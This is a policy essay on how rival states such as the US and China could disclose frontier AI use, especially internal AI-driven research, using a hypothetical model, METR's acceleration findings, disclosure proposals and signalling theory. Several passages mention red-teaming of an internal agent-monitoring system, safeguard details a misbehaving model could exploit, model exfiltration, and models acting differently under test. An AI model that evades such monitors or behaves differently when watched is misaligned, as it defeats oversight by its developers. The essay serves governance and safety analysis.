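An exchange about military use would leave out the developer's own researchers, who use 9 per cent of Tern's computing time to design and test the next model. The defence ministry can use only the current Tern, but the researchers may produce a successor strong enough to change a rival's whole estimate of the danger.

Outsiders have less evidence about a company's use of its own models to speed up AI research because there is no outside customer. The researchers need no contract, payment or identity check, and no other business would notice if they changed what they were doing. They may also be using a model that nobody outside the company has tried. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), and a company may never release a model at all.

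Here too, a rival can't fully understand how a model is used without knowing what it can do. "Translation" gives a rival a fair idea of what the defence ministry does with Tern, however well Tern translates. But "designing the next model" could mean that Tern corrects engineers' code, or that thousands of copies of it invent and test new training methods with little human help. To tell the difference, a rival would need to know how good Tern is at research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one. A table of users that leaves out capability will not reassure a government that fears this is happening in secret.

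### How much AI research AI already does

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks the model completes half the time. On largely software-based tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

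Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and models are harder to train for that decision. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Nobody yet knows how far the gains in checkable work will carry over to this kind of work.

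Models do much worse where success is hard to score. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So models are already strong at improving something people can measure, but they are still weak at working out what to measure.

The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees, reviewed internal data and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, was growing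 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

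In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he used to. But he considers explosive progress "far from inevitable", because experiments need chips and a shortage could still slow research down. That might reassure a rival with few chips, but perhaps not one with many.

Developers' own statements are less reliable than these measurements. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that one unreleased model, Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive on average. Such surveys are a poor guide to the speed of research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the size and framing of a staff survey, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such questions.

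### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal so far. It covers models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or testing other models. Publicly available models are included because they can do this work too. The proposal is written for regulators and the public, not rival states.

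| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks that Charnock and colleagues see |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where they are stronger, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal inference they take up | Competitors learn about strategy, such as a new training run long before release. If they see computing power shifting to internal use, they may speed up their own research. |
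| Usage | What tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Competitors learn about methods and new uses. Evidence of high autonomy may bring criticism or regulation. |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models, how it has tested its safeguards, and how models score on tests for misbehaviour | An attacker or a misbehaving model could use the details to get round the safeguards. |
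| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company responds to incidents | A company may avoid examining itself closely if it has to publish what it finds, or may excuse weak rules by pointing to a competitor's. |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. If progress has doubled in speed, developers now make about as much progress in 90 days as they used to make in six months, so a rival might want more frequent reports.

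For developers unwilling to disclose everything, they single out four questions: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures are in place, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it will respond, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Good answers would help a regulator prevent accidents. A rival state would learn most from the answer to the first question, since it bears directly on whether a company is hiding a much stronger model.

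The four do not include the amount of computing power devoted to internal use, although this might interest a rival most. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing a sudden increase could cause competitors to race, and suggest giving such figures privately to regulators when publishing a summary would not be safe enough. Private reporting protects a company from its competitors but gives a foreign government no information.

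### Who receives the reports

Several laws and proposals already deal with internal deployment, the use of a developer's own model inside the company.

| Rule | What it requires about internal use | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, quarterly summaries of risk assessments, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The public gets the framework. California's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest. |
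| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework and confidential quarterly summaries | The public gets the framework. State officials get the summaries. |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A description of how a model has been and will be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | A framework, periodic risk summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours that note any link to internal use | The public would get the framework. The US Commerce Department would get the rest. |

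These texts are mainly about catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployment. A company could comply without revealing how many chips or AI agents its research uses.

Beijing can see only the public frameworks, but the European Union's example shows that a foreign authority can obtain more. The American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 and so agreed to tell officials in Brussels how they use their models internally. The EU is a friendly power, and these companies want to sell there. China has neither advantage, since it is a rival and the companies do not offer their main services there.

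Pistillo calls it an open question whether even the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, which can include using it themselves, and in some cases to foreign systems whose output reaches users in the EU. But it excludes models and systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a release. A company could argue that the research exclusion covers a model it uses only to design other models, though the argument would be weaker if it also used the model for other work, such as drafting contracts.

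Washington has no better view of Chinese laboratories, and some of its advisers would rather spy on them than wait for a declaration. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist and Khan for the Institute for Progress, recommends that American intelligence agencies target the executives, research leaders and computer systems of Chinese AI laboratories. The think tank also favours research into verification and international cooperation. But if American agencies did target the laboratories, China would have good reason to suspect any inspector that Washington proposed.

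### Assessors inside the laboratories

American developers have begun to let outsiders examine their internal models and research. The METR team at Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny puts at about two and a half full-time staff, saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call the resulting report the first assessment of internal-deployment risk to cover several companies.

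These assessors can uncover what a company has missed or played down. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A declaration in which every sentence is defensible could mislead a rival in the same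 way.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with part of the company's risk assessment. METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers had to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's role comes close to that of Brundage's neutral auditor.

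The present arrangement would do little to reassure Beijing. METR is an American organisation, and it worked at Anthropic only because Anthropic let it. Lorica notes that it also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. No Chinese developer is known to host assessors on similar terms, so Washington would get no similar reassurance in return.

A version for rival states would need people both governments accept, perhaps from third countries, who have the same access to laboratories in each country. They could answer a short list of agreed questions, such as whether a company has a model much better at AI research than its public ones. The permitted answers might be "yes", "no" and "the company would not let us find out".

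The greatest difficulty is that the assessors would remember what they saw. Unlike an inspector who has counted missiles, an assessor who has seen a better way to train models may be able to give it to others by describing it in a few sentences. The weaknesses that the METR employee found would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Both governments would therefore want to control who the assessors were, whom they met afterwards and where they worked next.

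### Publishing the research itself

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, would deal with this difficulty by giving up most of the secrets. Its Plan A, released in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040, according to Gan. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor, calls a joint regulatory system with China the linchpin. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal and not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

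Plan A would physically separate serving customers from research. Ordinary data centres could run only approved models, and most customers' requests would stay private. Developers would train models and run experiments in special research centres, and any AI agent doing AI research would have to work there too. American and Chinese auditors would make sure these centres logged everything. The public could read nearly all the code, experiments and results almost immediately, but the finished models and some of the training data would stay inside the centres.

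To stop anyone from stealing a model, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost twelve days, compared with 13 minutes over a fast connection. A copy of all outgoing data would also go into a public database, so a thief would have to hide the pieces of the model in ordinary-looking reports.

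The AI Futures Project thinks this openness would weaken the motive to race, because a company that found a better method would have to share it with every competitor. But the published methods would also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan, compared with just under half if auditors released only redacted reports, and about a seventh if researchers and auditors had to stay inside a sealed site. It still prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

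*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness but objects that the plan explains at length how governments would see what every chip was doing, without explaining how they would decide what to do about it. That gap is serious in a treaty but matters less for a confidence-building measure, which only has to let each side see what the other is doing.

Two states could copy the separate buildings without publishing any research. If Tern's developer moved all its research to one declared site, a rival would know where to look for a successor, and the 40,000 businesses could keep their privacy. An engineer could still ask a copy of Tern in an ordinary data centre to suggest a new training method, but would need research chips to find out whether the method worked.

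### What two governments could declare

A declaration between states needs items that both sides can count. The table uses invented figures for Tern, which runs on 50,000 chips.

| Item | Tern's entry | How a rival could check it | How the developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on research | 4,500 chips, or 9% of the total | Account for all the chips and rerun samples of the declared work | Label some research as customer service |
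| Work done by research agents | 40 billion tokens a day from about 9,300 agents | Compare tamper-evident logs with the chips' capacity | Use fewer but faster agents, or run them through a customer's account |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | The best internal model completes 78% of the eight-hour software tasks, against 71% for Tern | Have assessors run agreed tests on both | Leave out a stronger model by calling it unfinished |
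| Human review | Experts review 60% of changes to the training process | Draw changes at random and question the reviewers | Approve changes without reading them, or combine many into one |
| Longest run without human steering | Three days | Inspect logs and interview staff | Have somebody click "continue" every few hours |
| Pace of progress | 1.6 times the average of the two previous years | Have an outside evaluator repeat the calculation | Choose the benchmarks that give the lowest figure |

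Computing power is the best starting point, because it has a physical basis and a rival may already want a count of the chips. But disclosures about how it is used become harder to check as agents do more of the research. Sensors can distinguish training from serving customers under test conditions. They will miss more of the research as agents take it on, because an agent that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments runs inference, just like a chatbot that answers a bank's customers.

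A developer could also easily reclassify research as business use. A contractor that used Tern to write training data for Tern's successor would count as one of the 40,000 businesses. The two governments could close this loophole by counting any work that helps build a new model as research, whoever does it. An auditor would then have to look at what customers were producing, and many customers would object.

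The number of agents is a poor measure by itself. Suppose 2,000 of the 4,500 research chips run agents and together produce 40 billion tokens a day. If each agent works at 50 tokens a second, about 9,300 agents are working at once. If the developer speeds each one up to 200 tokens a second, about 2,300 agents can produce the same amount, so the declared number falls by three-quarters with no drop in output. Tokens are a better unit, though still imperfect because a better model can do more with each token.

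None of these items would rule out a leap that came from one good idea. A small team might use a few hundred chips to find a much more efficient training method. The first sign of this in the declaration might be a jump in the last row, the pace of progress, after the leap had begun. The lead of internal models over public ones would probably give an earlier warning, if assessors could test unfinished models.

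Most of the checks are also not ready, so early declarations would have to rely mostly on assessors and interviews. Fist and Khan cite an optimistic estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology for AI.

### Calming a fear or confirming it

Disclosure could reassure a rival that overestimates how much AI speeds up research. A government that knows only that AI writes much of a laboratory's code might assume that research has become ten times as fast. It should be relieved to learn that research is about twice as fast and that a shortage of chips may still slow progress. Regular reports would also help the rival assess later rumours, since it could compare new claims with earlier figures.

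The METR assessment, however, seems to have alarmed more people than it reassured. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The honest figure was higher than some of the best-informed people outside the companies had expected. A Chinese analyst who had made a similar forecast would have had to tell Beijing that the Americans were extending their lead faster than expected.

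Beijing might then move more chips from customers to research. If it declared this truthfully, Washington would see the increase that Charnock and colleagues warn about and might respond in kind, with each side reacting to accurate information. A disclosed figure can frighten a rival government even if that country's companies learn nothing about methods from it. The usual defence of openness doesn't cover this risk. Fist and Khan argue that companies could share general technical measures fairly safely because the leading companies in both countries probably know them already, which may be true of the know-how but doesn't address how governments would react.

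Keeping the figures secret would only delay this problem. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, so a rival that watches only those may be calm at first and then be shocked by a stronger model. It would then have less time to respond, and in Gan's model that time shrinks anyway as both sides acquire more chips.

Disclosure is more likely to calm a rival if it comes with a limit, because the rival then learns where the acceleration is supposed to stop. Tern's developer might promise to give 90 days' notice before using more than 6,000 chips for research, or to have a person review any change to the training process before agents make it. Without such a promise, a rising figure in the declaration would only worry the rival.

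Proposals for limits vary in strictness. Fist and Khan would have the government set thresholds for dangerous automation and encourage any company that crossed one to move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous advances in capability, including much of the research behind them.

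A limit that applied equally to both countries would favor the leader at first, since it would slow the follower's attempt to catch up. China would probably want something in exchange, and under Plan A it would get the leader's published research. That might be enough to persuade China to negotiate, but it is also a good reason to expect the United States to refuse.

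## Would an accurate declaration change a rival's mind?

Suppose the two governments exchange declarations anyway, and every row of the declaration about Tern is true. The rival doesn't know that, and even if it did, it couldn't tell from the declaration whether the other state would exploit an advantage if it had one. A hostile government whose army had so far used Tern only for translation could truthfully submit the same declaration.

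### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. A costly signal is an action that would be harder or more expensive for a hostile state than for a peaceful one. If both would pay the same for sensors and seals, a rival learns very little from the expense alone.

Bayes' rule shows how far a disclosure should move a rational observer:

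odds that the state is peaceful, after disclosure = odds before × (chance that a peaceful state discloses ÷ chance that a hostile one does)

If 90 of 100 peaceful states and 80 of 100 hostile ones disclose how they use frontier AI, 90 of the 170 disclosing states are peaceful. An observer who thought a state was 50 per cent likely to be peaceful should raise that estimate only to 53 per cent when it discloses. If checks deter most hostile states, so that only 20 disclose, the estimate should rise to 82 per cent (90 out of 110). The table repeats the calculation for more suspicious observers.

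| Belief beforehand that the state is peaceful | It discloses, unchecked | It stays silent, unchecked | It discloses, with checks | It stays silent, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 33% | 82% | 11% |
| 33% | 36% | 20% | 69% | 6% |
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 33% | 1% |

Peaceful states also have secrets to protect, so the checks may deter some of them as well as hostile states, which these figures don't account for. If only 40 of the 100 peaceful states accepted the checks, disclosure would raise belief from 50 per cent to 67 instead of 82.

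Even perfect checks catch only states that would have to lie to appear harmless. If 40 of the 100 hostile states had nothing alarming to declare yet and disclosed truthfully, they would pass, and a rival's belief that a declaring state was not hostile could not rise above 69 per cent.

How sure a state must be that its rival is peaceful before it holds back depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In it, a peaceful state scores 2 if both sides hold back from competing, 1 if it alone competes, 0 if both compete and −1 if it alone holds back. If a peaceful rival would hold back and a hostile one would compete, the state does better on average by holding back once it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful. If the −1 were −9, it would have to be more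 than 90 per cent sure, and the 82 per cent from a checked declaration would not be enough. A government that fears losing a war to a rival's AI is probably closer to the second case.

### Which parts of the declaration cost something

Much of Tern's declaration is cheap talk.

| Part | Cost to a peaceful state | Extra cost to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Listing 40,000 businesses by class | Almost none | None |
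| Stating that the defence ministry only translates and orders parts | Almost none, if nobody checks | None, if nobody checks |
| Promising not to choose targets | None, if it has no such plans | None, unless somebody can catch it |
| Giving up targeting in practice, for instance by disconnecting Tern from drone and satellite feeds | A weaker defence if war comes | Loses a tool for the attack it is planning |
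| Admitting inspectors | Some secrets | The risk of exposure |
| Accepting a 90-day delay before a new military version can run | Slower repairs and a slower response to an attack | Loses surprise |

The last three should reassure a rival most, but they also have drawbacks for a peaceful state. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, see a "Goldilocks problem". When a state feels insecure, a signal large enough to be convincing is too dangerous to send, but when it feels safe, hostile states can take the risk of sending the signal too.

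Kydd's answer is to begin with a moderately important step. Peaceful and hostile states both lose if a rival exploits their restraint, but only the hostile state also gives up a chance to exploit the rival. So in theory there is always some first step that a peaceful state would risk and a hostile one would not, however little the two rivals trust each other. For Tern, listing the businesses would be too small a step, and opening the defence ministry's logs would be too large. An auditor at the commercial data centres, with the 90-day delay, might be about right.

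### Testing the theory on students

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who produced 8,046 observations. The software paired players at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile" by setting what they could earn. Players knew their own type but not their partner's. They knew only whether the chance of a benign partner was one in three, one in two or two in three. They chose twice whether to cooperate. The top prize for the second choice was a dollar, and the first choice was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

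The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first choice was worth least, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. When it was worth most, they made nearly 85 per cent of those moves, but few benign players took the risk of cooperating. Pairs of benign players did best when the first choice had an intermediate value.

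Players still did much worse than the theory predicted. The theory implied that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. But when players began with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at middling stakes. Kydd had concluded that initial distrust need not matter, but it mattered a great deal in the laboratory. Students playing for a dollar are poor substitutes for military planners, though there is no obvious reason to expect planners to be more trusting.

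Surveys suggest that people also give bad news more weight than good news. *Quick on the Draw* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as good evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. By the same logic, one undeclared military use of Tern could outweigh several years of accurate declarations.

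In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested how Americans interpreted Iran's concessions in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Those who had needed the least reassurance were the most willing to change their minds, so the concessions divided opinion further. A declaration might likewise persuade the officials in Beijing who already favoured talks and leave the others more suspicious of their colleagues.

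### How leaders have read reassuring moves

Leaders have discounted signals that required much greater sacrifices than publishing a table of users. In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Dulles treated a move from military to civilian work as a threat, and a rival could see Tern's 40,000 businesses the same way.

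Mikhail Gorbachev had more success in changing a rival's mind, but it took time. In December 1988 he promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The following month the new American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Opinion in Washington shifted decisively only during 1989, as Gorbachev let communist governments in eastern Europe fall, which few hostile leaders would have done.

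The declaration's effect also depends on who reads it. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how British and American leaders and their intelligence agencies judged the intentions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and vivid events, while the agencies counted weapons. Tern's table provides neither kind of evidence, so an agency would probably look at the number of chips instead, and a president would probably rely on what Xi had said in person.

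A move meant to reassure can look like preparation for an attack. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a crisis simulation in the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to show restraint. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to launch combat operations and harder to hit. Similarly, moving Tern's military copy to a separate site would make it easier to distinguish from the civilian copies, but it might also look like preparing to protect it in a war.

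### Lonergan on the Cold War record

Lonergan thinks Cold War confidence-building measures shed some light on what Washington and Beijing could achieve, but that today's geopolitics and the nature of AI bring new difficulties and opportunities. She judges the planned dialogue and incident channel by a modest standard, whether they might reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) had earlier argued that such measures could lower the risks in cyberspace, where arms control was absent, but also identified their limits.

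By that standard, the Cold War measures had some success. Washington and Moscow used their direct line during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for close encounters between their warships and aircraft, and their navies then consulted regularly about it. But these measures dealt with events that both sides could see, such as a destroyer coming too close to a cruiser.

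It is hard to tell whether such measures improve relations or better relations make them possible. HCSS (2021), a Dutch think tank, notes that the 1972 agreement came at a high point of superpower diplomacy, and argues that a version for cyberspace would suit neither today's politics nor how cyber operations work. But Zhou, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, argues that professional contacts and verifiable measures survived despite the hostility, and he would extend them to AI.

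Both can be right if the measures depend more on shared fear than on goodwill. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* traces the Cold War measures to a common interest in avoiding accidental war, and the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that AI talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. This is a stronger argument for the incident channel than for a declaration of use, because neither side wants an accident, but a state may well benefit if its rival is uncertain how that state uses AI.

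### What states told UNIDIR

In May 2024 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked delegates from selected member states, with every UN regional group represented, to rate possible confidence-building measures for AI from 1 to 4, first for political acceptability and then for expected impact. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, reports the averages, some of which follow.

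| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on priorities and principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
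| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas calls the results illustrative, and a larger group might have scored the measures differently. Gaps of a tenth or two probably mean nothing.

Under the most acceptable measure in the survey, a state would reveal only its plans, and the measure with the highest expected impact concerns particular uses. This is mildly encouraging for use-based transparency. However, delegates preferred funding training in legal reviews to publishing information about their own reviews, which Puscas thinks may reflect a reluctance to share. The survey included no measure under which states would declare who uses their AI, so it gives no direct evidence that they would do so.

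### What Washington and Beijing want to know

Chinese statements mostly concern misuse and miscalculation. Lonergan writes that an official Chinese paper warned in 2021 that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and undermine mutual trust. She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party. Beijing might therefore care about a use that Tern's declaration does not mention, such as writing propaganda for Chinese readers. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, would begin the renewed dialogue with misuse by non-state actors, especially cyberattacks and biological threats. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI and national security, discusses the same two threats as shared concerns in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

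American experts are often more interested in China's progress. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing. She values talks because they show where Chinese AI is going and what succeeds or fails. Without them, she says, Washington could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to disclose less.

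Other experts favour less ambitious steps. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

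So there is little public demand in either capital for a list of users, though there is some interest in particular military uses. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. Its purpose is to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. Tern's promise to stay out of nuclear command would therefore probably interest a rival more than what it discloses about the other 96 per cent of its computing time.

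### How disclosure backfires

An accurate declaration could provoke a rival by revealing that it is behind. In October 1961 the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, disclosed in a speech that the United States had far more nuclear striking power than the Soviet Union. He wanted to steady allies and deter Moscow during the Berlin crisis, but many historians count the exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. A declaration that Tern already served every branch of an army could have a similar effect on a rival whose own army was still running trials.

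Exchanging tables would not solve this problem, because two tables side by side make a lead easier to see. Partial disclosure helps more, because the state could hide exactly how far ahead it was by giving only a rough share of computing time for its defence ministry and describing purposes by category. However, these vaguer figures would also reassure its rival less.

A state that truthfully declares it uses no frontier AI in air defence could show an enemy where to attack. Reciprocal disclosure, in the matched steps Brundage suggests, is more useful here, and it works best when both states are equally exposed. If Washington already publishes half of what it is offering to disclose and Beijing publishes very little, Beijing gives up more by filling in the same row of the declaration. States could also leave out any row that concerns their ability to survive a first strike.

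Once checked disclosure becomes normal, silence looks suspicious. An observer who had put the chance that a state is peaceful at 50 per cent should lower it to 11 per cent if that state stays silent. Puscas notes that even voluntary measures create an expectation of compliance, and that states react sternly when another abruptly abandons a long-standing practice. Anxious governments can also read meaning into ordinary gaps and changes. In the early 1980s the KGB, watching for a surprise nuclear attack, told its officers in London to count the lit windows at the defence ministry and check whether the price paid to blood donors had risen, although British donors were unpaid.

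A single missed return is less alarming when disclosure is repeated, because the rival can compare it with the state's record. Suppose checked disclosure has raised the rival's belief that the state is peaceful to 82 per cent, and that peaceful states miss 5 per cent of their quarterly returns while hostile ones miss 10 per cent. One missed return should lower that belief to 69 per cent. A second, if independent of the first, should lower it to 53 per cent, the same level as after one unchecked declaration. The two governments could reduce this effect by agreeing on a grace period and allowing "withheld" as an answer, with a limit on how often either could use it.

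Repetition also lets states begin with small steps. If each exchange is 1.5 times as likely from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, four independent exchanges are slightly stronger evidence than the single checked declaration in the table. The exchanges would seldom be fully independent, though, since a state that can fool an auditor once can probably do it again. States can also respond to withheld information by withholding their own. Russia suspended its participation in its last strategic arms treaty with the United States in February 2023 and stopped sending data on its forces. By June, the United States was withholding most of its own data.
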